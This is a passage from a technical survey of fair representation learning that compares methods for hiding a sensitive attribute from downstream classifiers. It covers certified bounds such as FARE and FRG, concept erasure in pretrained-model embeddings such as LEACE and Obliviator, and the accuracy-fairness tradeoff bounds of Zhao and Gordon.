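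For each method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues split the data at random 15 times. On each split they tried 100 settings with the fairness penalty switched off, kept the one that predicted Y best, and retrained it at 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits. They then used an automated machine learning (AutoML) tool, which tries many kinds of model and keeps the best, to predict S from the codes. That took another 110,000 fits.

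| Methods | Type of code | AutoML's guesses of S at high fairness weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variational fair autoencoder, Moyer and colleagues' autoencoder, network with random binary units | Random | Near chance |
| The same binary network without randomness | Fixed, a few possible values per unit | Near chance |
| Adversarial training, MMD penalty, a normalizing flow, LFR | Fixed, continuous | Often well above chance |

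The binary network has two versions. In the first, each unit outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the input. The second replaces the randomness with rounding (quantization). Both versions hid the sensitive attribute S at high fairness weights, so coarse codes can hide it without noise.

LFR's poor result depends partly on the implementation used. Cerrato and colleagues read the original method as assigning each person to one prototype at random, but the public one they used always returns the same continuous values for the same person.

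On COMPAS, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and fair decisions than any other method, but the codes it produced still contained information about ethnicity that AutoML could recover. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the network's final layer may be a weak classifier. If S and Y are correlated, a model that predicts Y poorly also tends to treat the groups alike, whatever the codes contain.

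The comparison may be somewhat unfair to individual methods, because Cerrato and colleagues chose every method's settings for accuracy alone, and other settings might have hidden S better. But the difference between continuous codes and random or coarse ones appeared across the datasets.

### One-to-one networks remove nothing

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this divide. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights A, adds a constant b and applies a function σ to each resulting number:

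layer(x) = σ(A · x + b)

Common choices of σ, such as tanh and the sigmoid, are one-to-one, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Cerrato and colleagues prove that if every layer is one-to-one and involves no randomness, then:

I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

The proof treats the network as a relabeling of records. If every record has its own code, anyone who knows the code could in principle work out the record, so the entropies H(Z) and H(X) are equal, as are H(Z, S) and H(X, S). The mutual information I(Z; S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S) therefore equals I(X; S).

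If an encoder divides every income by a million, a bank can multiply by a million and recover the incomes. Relabeling the data this way also leaves the total variation distance between the groups unchanged, so the largest possible parity gap is the same as with the original data.

The theorem does not cover networks that use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and can therefore merge different records. Such a network can remove information about S, but training may not make it do so. When Cerrato and colleagues used ReLU in the adversarial method, AutoML predicted S about equally well across fairness weights, and the network did not consistently remove the information. One obstacle is that, if features take only discrete values, the information in Z changes only when records merge or separate. Otherwise it is constant, so gradient-based training has no direction to follow.

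Computers also have finite precision, so different inputs can end up with the same code. For example, the sigmoid of any number is below 1, but standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 for all inputs above about 17. A producer can create the same effect deliberately by storing codes with very few bits or by sorting people into clusters.

The theorem is least convincing for layers with fewer units than input features. Cerrato and colleagues assume without proof that these layers are also one-to-one, but this is not true in general. In the age-and-area example, a layer with one unit could give area a weight of zero. Its output would then depend only on age, which by itself reveals nothing about group membership, so the layer would remove all information about S even though tanh is one-to-one.

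Most weights do not have this effect when features take a limited number of values. If age and area are each 0 or 1 and have weights of 1 and 0.37, the four combinations give four different sums, and a classifier can still recover the group exactly. A narrow network can therefore hide S, but is not guaranteed to.

Where the theorem applies, it shows that the codes contain information about the hidden attribute, but not that an attack will succeed. The closer together the groups' codes are, the more data a classifier may need to separate them. Still, the AutoML results show that a user with ordinary tools can often extract some of this information.

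### What a certificate has to provide

A certificate is an upper bound, holding with stated confidence, on the unfairness of every downstream classifier. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) sets out what makes a certificate useful in practice. The bound should hold with high probability for the producer's finite sample, not just on average over many samples or in the limit of infinite data. It should not depend on assumptions about the data distribution or the models users will train. The producer must also be able to compute it on real data and get a value below 1, because no parity gap can exceed 1.

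The bounds behind most adversarial methods fail this test because they rely on the best possible adversary, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary neural encoder. The four methods below deal with this problem in different ways.

### Adding noise to the codes

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study when a sample can reveal how much a representation leaks. Suppose an encoder has K equally common codes and everyone with a given code belongs to the same group, but the producer does not know which group goes with which code. After testing n people, the producer knows the group only for codes that have already appeared. The chance that a new person has a code the producer has never seen is:

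(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

If there are 1,000 equally likely codes, a new person's code has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 people. With a million codes, the chance is 99.9%, so the test would find almost no link between codes and groups, even though a bank with enough data could separate the groups perfectly.

To extend this reasoning to other encoders, Gitiaux and Rangwala use the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z:

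I_χ²(X; Z) = average of [P(z | x) / P(z) − 1]²

The average is over people's features x and, independently, codes z. For a deterministic encoder with K codes, the result is K − 1. For a one-to-one encoder of continuous features, it can be infinite. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove for deterministic encoders that when it is infinite, no test based on a finite sample is reliable for every population, and they conjecture the same for random encoders. If it is finite, the error of a suitable test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

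A producer can ensure that it is finite by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the code. If r is the greatest length that a code can have before the noise, then:

I_χ²(X; Z) ≤ exp(r² / σ²)

average error of the test ≤ 2 · exp(r² / 2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group and r = 1, the limit on the error is 0.07 for σ = 1 and 0.30 for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.25, the limit exceeds 100, which is too large to be useful.

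Gitiaux and Rangwala compared this method with two adversarial ones on artificial data. In each case they recorded the parity gap found by the producer's own test and the gap found by a new classifier trained to predict S.

| Data | Method | Producer's test | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spiral surfaces | Adversary, cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Two spiral surfaces | Adversary, group-normalized | 0.04 | 0.80 |
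| Two spiral surfaces | Noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Images of shapes | Adversary, cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Images of shapes | Adversary, group-normalized | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Images of shapes | Noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Noise made the producer's test far more accurate, but the new classifier's gap was still somewhat larger both times, so the test result was not an upper bound. With more noise, the test result exceeded the gap of every classifier tried on the spirals, and the same is reported for Adult and Heritage Health. The noise can also destroy useful detail. On the spirals, the reconstruction error was 1.19, compared with 0.09 or less for the adversarial methods.

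In one experiment on Adult, adding noise did not clearly worsen the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but the noise level was only 0.015. If codes can have a length of 1, the formula gives an extremely large limit at that level. The evidence for reliability on Adult therefore comes from the classifiers Gitiaux and Rangwala tried, not from their theorem.

Jovanović and colleagues object that r is very hard to compute for a neural network, and that the theorem limits only the average error over many possible samples. A producer could solve the first problem by shortening any code that exceeds a fixed length. The second is more serious because Markov's inequality, the simplest way to turn a limit on an average into a 95% guarantee, makes the limit 20 times larger, so even the limit of 0.07 would become useless.

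### Calculating the best adversary

Balunović and colleagues instead choose an encoder for which the producer can calculate the best adversary. Their method, fair normalizing flows (FNF), uses a type of invertible neural network called a normalizing flow. This network is designed so that one can easily calculate how much it stretches or compresses the space around each point. If the producer knows the density of the original records, meaning how concentrated people are around each x, it can calculate the density of the codes:

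log p_Z(z) = log p_X(f⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹/∂z|

The last term accounts for the stretching. For example, if f doubles a single feature, the codes spread over twice the range and their density halves.

A single flow for everyone would be one-to-one, so it would hide nothing. The theorem does not apply to FNF because FNF trains a separate flow for each group, f₀ and f₁, so people from different groups can have the same code. The best adversary then guesses the group in which code z has the higher density. The producer estimates how well this adversary does by drawing artificial records from the two groups' input densities and encoding them. With about 87,400 records per group, the true total variation distance is at most 0.01 above the estimate with 95% confidence.

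For categorical data, the producer can match the groups directly. Suppose records of types A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0, but 20%, 30% and 50% of group 1. The producer can rank the types within each group by frequency and pair those of equal rank. Type C in group 1 is then paired with type A in group 0, and the groups' codes have identical distributions. However, type C people in group 1 may repay far less often than type A people in group 0. Balunović and colleagues therefore also construct a mapping that pairs only types with the same predicted label, and choose at random between the two mappings to balance fairness and accuracy.

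On Adult, the certificate limited any adversary's accuracy to 61.1%, which corresponds to a parity gap of at most 22 points. A new adversary reached 59.6%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.4%, about 1.5 points lower than with the three adversarial methods. On Heritage Health, one classifier's parity gap fell from 39 to 8 points and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The codes also remained useful for new tasks. When Balunović and colleagues reused a Heritage Health encoder to predict two groups of medical conditions, accuracy stayed at 73.8% for one and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for the other.

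The certificate depends on the densities, which a producer normally has to estimate. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the truth, the certificate is too low by at most ε, but they concede that ε is often impossible to calculate. In their experiments, they left out uninformative features to make estimation easier. They then trained small neural networks as adversaries to check that none exceeded the limit, which is reassuring but is the kind of evidence a certificate is supposed to replace.

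Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FNF, point out that guaranteed density estimates generally require restrictive assumptions, such as that the density changes smoothly. FNF also needs S for every new applicant to choose the right flow, which creates the same legal risk as full repair.

### FARE: an encoder with few possible outputs

FARE avoids estimating densities by limiting the encoder to k possible codes, or cells. The producer then only has to estimate each group's share of each cell, and standard statistical methods give reliable bounds on such proportions.

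The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions about their features. At each step, the training algorithm chooses the question that gives the lowest value of:

(1 − γ) · Gini_Y + γ · (0.5 − Gini_S), where Gini = 2p(1 − p)

For Gini_Y, p is the share of people in the cell with a positive label, and for Gini_S it is the share in group 1. The first term is low if nearly everyone in the cell has the same label, and the second is low if the groups are evenly mixed. With γ = 0.5, a cell in which 90% of people repay and the groups are the same size scores 0.09. The same cell would score 0.25 if 90% of its members came from one group.

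Everyone in a cell gets the same code, made up of the cell's median for each numerical feature and its most common value for each categorical one. This makes the codes easy to interpret. For example, one cell in a six-cell tree contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. The tree doesn't use S, so the producer doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

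The certificate takes three calculations, each with its own small chance of error:

- From the training data, the producer estimates the overall size of each group, with a margin for sampling error.
- From data not used to build the tree, it calculates an upper limit on each group's share of every cell.
- From a third dataset, it estimates how common each cell is and averages the limits, again with a margin.

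The result is an upper limit on the best adversary's balanced accuracy. Doubling this limit and subtracting 1 gives the certificate. Jovanović and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5%.

In the earlier example with codes A, B and C, the largest possible gap was 10 points. Suppose the producer already knows that the groups are equally large, and that a sample of 10,000 people matches the true proportions exactly.

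| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of the larger group | 55.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Upper limit on that share | 57.4% | 52.3% | 62.4% |

The limits average 57.1% when weighted by how common each code is. If the producer uses another 10,000 people to estimate those weights, the margin for error adds about 0.2 points. The best adversary's balanced accuracy is therefore at most 57.3%, and the certificate is 2 · 0.573 − 1, or 14.6 points. The certificate would be about 24 points with 1,000 people in each sample and about 11 with 100,000.

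Adding cells makes the certificate looser because each cell contains fewer people. If the producer divided a sample of 10,000 people equally among 100 perfectly balanced cells, the certificate would be about 34 points even though the true gap was zero. Results on the ACSIncome data for California show the same effect. The measured gap in the table is that of a neural network trained on the codes.

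| Priority | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap (points) | Certificate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

In the main experiments, FARE's most accurate encoders lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy compared with the original features. Its certified bounds on unfairness were often comparable to the gaps measured for other methods. The statistical procedure works for any encoder with finitely many codes, but clustering that ignored fairness gave much worse results than FARE's tree.

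Jovanović and colleagues also attacked one set of FARE codes for Heritage Health, with age as S. The certified upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points, and the original classifier had a gap of 26.2. They trained 24 other classifiers, including neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, half to predict the label and half to predict S. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but none exceeded the certified limit.

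FARE did less well when Jovanović and colleagues reused its codes for new tasks. For one group of medical conditions, an encoder with a certified limit of 12 points on unfairness gave 69.5% accuracy. Another FARE encoder gave 74.4%, but its certified limit was 55 points, which offers little protection. A competing method without a certificate reached 78.3%.

The 5% error probability applies to a single tree that the producer fixes before certifying it. If a producer certifies many trees on the same data and publishes the one with the lowest certificate, the chance that this certificate is too low can be well above 5%.

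### FRG: a chosen limit, or no solution

With FARE, the producer builds an encoder and then finds out what it can certify. In Luo and colleagues' FRG framework, the user instead starts by choosing a limit ε on the parity gap and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. FRG then returns either an encoder or the message "no solution found".

FRG splits the training data into a large part and a small part. In candidate selection, it trains a variational autoencoder on the large part to reconstruct records as well as possible while keeping an estimated upper bound on the gap between the groups below ε. In adversarial inference, it freezes this encoder and trains a separate adversary on the codes for the large part. The fairness test then applies the adversary to the small part, which FRG has not used before, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the gap. FRG releases the encoder only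 if this limit is at most ε. It does not try again after a failure, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

Candidate selection reuses the same data many times, so its estimate of the gap tends to be too low. Luo and colleagues compensate by multiplying the estimated bound by a factor α. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, when α was 1.5 or below, FRG never found a solution. When α was 2, it always did, but the codes predicted the label with an AUC of only 0.59. When α was 2.25 or above, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

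The fairness test uses a standard t-interval:

upper limit = mean difference + t · (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of pairs, each with one person from each group, and the difference is between the adversary's outputs for the two people. A matching lower limit covers gaps in the other direction. Suppose the test sample has 1,000 pairs, with codes A, B and C in the same proportions as before, and δ = 0.1. If the adversary picks out people with code C, it selects 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The mean difference is 0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.61 and t is 1.65, so the upper limit is 0.132. The encoder passes if ε = 0.15, but it fails if ε = 0.12, and FRG then returns no solution.

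This limit is lower than FARE's largely because FRG tests one adversary instead of bounding every cell separately. But the guarantee assumes that this adversary is the best possible, and FRG only approximates the best adversary by training a model. Suppose training went badly and the adversary picked out people with code B, who make up 30% of both groups. The mean difference would be zero and the upper limit 3.4 points. FRG would then approve the encoder for ε = 0.04, even though a bank could produce a gap of 10 points. A larger test sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate for the poor adversary more precise.

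Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult and Heritage Health, with sex as S, and on California's ACSIncome data, with marital status in five categories as S. They set δ to 0.1, so the guarantee should hold with 90% confidence, and trained every method on 20 random training sets for each limit. The limits ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on the first two datasets and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the third. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials and found a solution in at least 90%.

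Twenty trials are a fairly weak test of a 90% guarantee. Even if FRG's true failure rate were 20%, it would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most twice in 20 trials.

Four of the six competing methods (LAFTR and the methods of Song, Zhao and Gupta and their colleagues) often exceeded the limit on test data, although Luo and colleagues had chosen settings that met it on validation data where possible. Failures were more common when the new classifier predicted S and when the limit was strict. Moyer and colleagues' method usually met the limits for the original tasks on Adult and Heritage Health, but it failed more often when a new classifier predicted age from the Heritage Health codes. These comparisons favor FRG somewhat, because it includes a safety margin for sampling error, while the settings for these five methods only had to meet the limit on the validation data.

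FARE was the only competitor that consistently stayed within the limits, but it tended to predict less accurately than FRG, especially under strict limits. Its certificates were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted, and it sometimes gave the same certificate for several limits. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its small number of possible codes.

FARE's certificate holds for every classifier that uses its codes, whereas FRG's guarantee depends on the strength of its trained adversary. Luo and colleagues checked FRG's codes with neural networks rather than with an automated search like the one Cerrato and colleagues ran. FRG's encoder also takes S as an input, so a producer who follows this design must know each new applicant's group.

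## Removing group information from the embeddings of pretrained models

Many data users now train a small classifier on embeddings instead of a table of features. A large pretrained model turns each text, image or row of data into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Retraining the large model for fairness is expensive, so the data producer removes group information from the embeddings instead. Here X is the original embedding and Z is the modified one.

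*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of X-rays instead of the images, because embeddings take less storage and training new models on them takes less computation. But embeddings can reveal patients' demographic characteristics. In the scheme the paper studies, a hospital that knows the demographic attribute S for its own patients fits a cleaning function once and applies it to every embedding before release.

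### Repeated projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. The producer trains a linear classifier to guess S, which yields a direction w along which the groups differ, and then removes that direction from every embedding:

x′ = x − (w · x) · w, where w has length 1

Another linear classifier may still distinguish the groups, so the producer trains a new one on the transformed embeddings and repeats the process until none does better than guessing.

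The table applies this to an example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). The first number in each embedding contains no information about the group. The second is the first plus 1 in group 1, and the first minus 1 in group 0. All four embeddings are equally common.

| | Original | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
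| Group 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Group 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Group 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

INLP's first classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which separates the groups perfectly. After the projection, group 1 still averages 0.5 and group 0 averages −0.5. A second round removes this difference but turns every embedding into (0, 0), which also erases the harmless first number.

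The same thing happens on a larger scale in real embeddings. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about parts of speech from the 768-dimensional embeddings of BERT, a language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

### LEACE

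That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), replaces the repeated search with a condition:

Cov(Z_i, S) = 0 for every number i in the embedding

With two groups, this means that both have the same average embedding. Among all linear functions (with a constant added) that achieve this, LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups its formula simplifies to:

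z = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

c lists the covariance of each number in X with S, Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and x̄ is the average embedding. In the example, c is (0, 0.5), and the formula replaces the second number with the first, which gives an average squared change of 1. Setting the second number to zero would also equalize the averages, but with an average squared change of 2. The producer needs S to calculate c but not to clean a new embedding.

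Belrose and colleagues prove that the groups' average embeddings are equal if and only if no linear predictor of S does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Equal averages are sufficient because, under a convex loss, replacing the predictions within a group with their average never increases the group's average loss. When the average embeddings are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for every group, so guessing that average for everyone does at least as well.

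Belrose and colleagues describe their condition as equivalent to statistical parity for linear predictors, by which they mean only that the groups' average scores are equal. As with LFR's parity term, this does not guarantee equal approval rates once a bank applies a cut-off.

Nonlinear classifiers can use even more of the information about S that LEACE leaves behind. In the age-and-area example, neither column has any covariance with S, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. He and colleagues tested this weakness on embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as Y and the other as S. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear attacker had an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as chance. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, because the covariances in a sample differ slightly from the true ones. Small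 neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. An AUC of 0.86 implies that some cut-off on the attacker's score selects the two groups at rates at least 47 percentage points apart.

LEACE can make an ordinary classifier fairer. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender information from BERT embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession from the resulting embeddings. They measured the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions.

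| | Accuracy on profession | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Cleaned embeddings | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Cleaned embeddings, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The last row matters most for a producer who shares embeddings, since the recipients will fit their own classifiers. In that case, cleaning reduced the difference by only a fifth.

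### When the group and the label are related

LEACE makes the groups' average embeddings equal, which conflicts with treating people with the same label alike. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay their loans, and that a linear score is on average one point higher for repayers than for defaulters in each group. If repayers had the same average score in both groups, and so did defaulters, group 0 would average 0.2 points more overall. LEACE removes that difference, so members of group 1 must score 0.2 points higher on average than members of group 0 with the same label. He et al. prove that whenever the group S and the label Y are related, embeddings that still predict Y linearly cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each label.

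The TC-LEACE variant equalizes the groups' average embeddings within each label, without requiring them to be equal overall. This makes it closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity, although it too controls only averages. The producer needs both Y and S to fit it, but then applies the same function to every embedding.

He and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The figures below are AUCs.

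| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier detects collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network detects collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker who knows the diagnosis detects the tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE preserved far more useful information for linear classifiers than LEACE did, and leaked about as much group information, which was a lot. In the celebrity photographs, most pairs of attributes were only weakly related. TC-LEACE had an advantage only for the strongly related pairs, and the planned test over all pairs was not significant.

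Another method, SPLINCE, sets the embeddings' covariance with S to zero while keeping their covariance with Y unchanged. But for two groups, SPLINCE and LEACE discard the same direction, so a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes identical predictions from either method's embeddings. On the X-rays, the AUCs of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

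One earlier proposal for medical embeddings made the leak worse. It subtracts the difference between the groups' averages from each record, according to the patient's group. He and colleagues tested a neural network that was also given the diagnosis, and its AUC for detecting the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher with the adjusted embeddings than with the originals. The subtraction also removes the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis, which pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in S.

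### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that hiding S from every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain S in encrypted form, and removing S would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. Later researchers have made practical progress without disproving the conjecture.

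In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) restrict the cleaning function to a projection because a more flexible function may damage unrelated information. They choose the projection so that the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. They don't assume the producer has task labels.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a sequence of encoders. Each encoder reduces the HSIC between the embedding and S while keeping the HSIC high with the original embedding and, if labels are available, with Y. Between encoders, the method rearranges the embedding so that the next encoder can preserve useful information more easily. After Elazar and Goldberg's attack on text representations, the failure of a single adversary would be weak evidence of erasure, so Akbari and colleagues attack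 each result with several nonlinear classifiers and report the highest accuracy.

On biographies and two sets of tweets, the best method before Obliviator still let an attacker guess S correctly 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. If the groups are the same size, an attacker who beats chance by 12 points shows that a later classifier could have a parity gap of 24 points. Obliviator brought attackers close to chance, but it often made predictions of Y considerably less accurate. Accuracy fell further when the training sample exaggerated the link between S and Y.

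Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost with a simpler design. As in the variational fair autoencoder, a decoder receives S and reconstructs the original embedding:

minimize (reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(Z, S)

The table compares results from four language models on biographies, at similar levels of gender leakage. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues used no profession labels.

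| Language model | Gender guessed | Profession predicted, Simai and colleagues | Profession predicted, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the larger group would be right about 56% of the time, so the LLaMA embeddings still leaked some information.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is exactly independent of S, no other deterministic representation independent of S retains more information about X. But the theorem assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of S. In biographies, profession is related to gender, so hiding gender completely must also remove some information about profession. The theorem also doesn't show that training on a finite sample achieves independence. The evidence that gender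 is hidden therefore still comes from the attackers the researchers tried, and a producer who needs a certificate would have to add one of the statistical tests described earlier.

### Fair text classifiers

Hiding S from every possible user is unnecessary if the only aim is one fair text classifier. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno and colleagues instead penalize dependence between a hidden layer of the classifier, Z_Y, and a hidden layer of the separate model that predicts S, Z_S:

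minimize (prediction error) + β · W(P(Z_Y, Z_S), P(Z_Y) · P(Z_S))

Here W is the earthmover distance. Leteno and colleagues compare hidden layers instead of predicted labels because choosing the most likely label provides no useful gradient for training. They avoid mutual information because the number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound can grow exponentially with the amount of mutual information.

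The separate model can learn from another dataset, so the texts used for the main task don't need sensitive labels. This is useful where the law restricts collecting such labels.

Leteno and colleagues repeat the objection that removing sensitive information from a classifier's inputs does not guarantee predictions independent of that information. The objection is fair to methods that remove only part of the information, but complete removal would guarantee independence. Their own penalty applies to one classifier's decisions, so it does not help another user who trains on the language model's original embeddings.

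### Tabular foundation models

Banks keep most of their data in tables, and pretrained models now exist for tables too. A tabular foundation model reads some labeled rows together with new ones and predicts the missing labels without further training. Kenfack and colleagues present one such model, FairTFM, in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026). It also lets the producer mark one column as sensitive. They pretrained it on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, they picked a random column as S and trained the model against an adversary that tried to guess S from the model's embeddings. A producer can therefore hide sex for one customer and age for another, and needs S only for the labeled rows.

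Kenfack and colleagues tested the embeddings on census income data from Alabama, with sex, race and age in turn as S. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on FairTFM's embeddings, on the original features, and on data cleaned with either LFR (the prototype method) or correlation removal. Correlation removal subtracts the part of each feature that can be predicted linearly from S. With boosted trees and sex as S, FairTFM gave better trade-offs than LFR, and correlation removal made the gaps much larger. It worked best with logistic regression.

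The subtraction may explain this. If men work 42.6 hours a week on average and women 37.4, and the groups are equally large, correlation removal turns a 40-hour week into 37.4 for a man and 42.6 for a woman. The averages now match, but a decision tree can use the decimals to tell the groups apart.

To check what the embeddings reveal, Kenfack and colleagues trained boosted trees to guess S. The AUC, averaged over the three attributes, was 0.783 with the original features and 0.542 with FairTFM at its highest fairness weight, 25. They also report that the AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but that figure is for a weight of 0.7. The two results do not describe the same encoder. Over 120 census tasks, FairTFM's own predictions show what the higher weight costs:

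| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, an ordinary tabular model | 77.0% | 12.1 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 |

FairTFM learns from rows that must include the label Y, so it does not suit a credit bureau that never sees repayment records. Its stated goal is to make embeddings independent of group within each label, but the adversary does not receive the new rows' labels, so training pushes the embeddings towards overall independence from group.

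### Fine-tuning

A user with access to the large model may fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the user's own task. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings the model computes for a given text or image, so a cleaning function fitted to the old embeddings may not remove S from the new ones. Fairness measured on the old cleaned embeddings therefore does not reliably predict fairness after fine-tuning.

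The evidence on this is indirect. In the biography experiment, refitting only the final linear classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement in true positive rates, and fine-tuning changes much more than that. Belrose and colleagues also erased a concept at every layer of a language model. They had to fit LEACE one layer at a time, because erasing the concept from an early layer changes the inputs to all later ones. They leave open whether a model trained under such constraints would learn to encode the protected attribute nonlinearly.

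Akbari and colleagues cleaned BERT embeddings after fine-tuning the model for a task. On biographies, the best earlier method left attackers 14 points above chance with the fine-tuned model and 8 points above chance with the original. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differed in whether the cleaning used labels. Obliviator brought attackers close to chance in both tests.

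A producer can avoid the problem by releasing only cleaned embeddings and withholding the original texts or images. Any network the user trains on these embeddings is then a downstream classifier. A guarantee for all classifiers would cover it, but LEACE's would not, because it holds only for linear classifiers. If the user needs to fine-tune the large model, someone has to clean and test the new embeddings afterwards, which requires data on S again.

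## Limits that no fixed representation escapes

Even if Z contained no information about S in the population that the data producer measured, it could still reduce accuracy, stop being fair when the population changes, allow unequal error rates on some tasks, and reveal membership in groups that the producer never considered.

### Accuracy when base rates differ

When base rates differ, demographic parity rules out perfect predictions, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the errors:

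error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base rate difference − demographic parity gap

If 60% of a group would repay and a bank approves 50% of the group, the bank is wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. The difference between two groups' base rates is at most the sum of three differences: between group 0's base rate and its approval rate, between the two groups' approval rates (the parity gap), and between group 1's approval rate and its base rate. The two groups' error rates plus the parity gap must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

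The gap can be at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the groups' codes. Substituting this distance for the gap gives a limit on accuracy that applies to every classifier trained on Z.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 19.7 points. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. A classifier could be right about every woman and wrongly predict low incomes for 19.7% of men. Men make up 67.3% of the data, so it would be wrong about 13.3% of people overall. If it were instead right about every man and wrongly predicted high incomes for 19.7% of women, it would be wrong about 6.4% of people overall. Maximizing overall accuracy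 under parity can therefore concentrate the errors in the smaller group.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network against an adversary on the Adult dataset, varying the weight given to fairness. The last column below shows the result of applying their bound to each measured gap.

| Fairness weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap (points) | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
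| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 16.9% |

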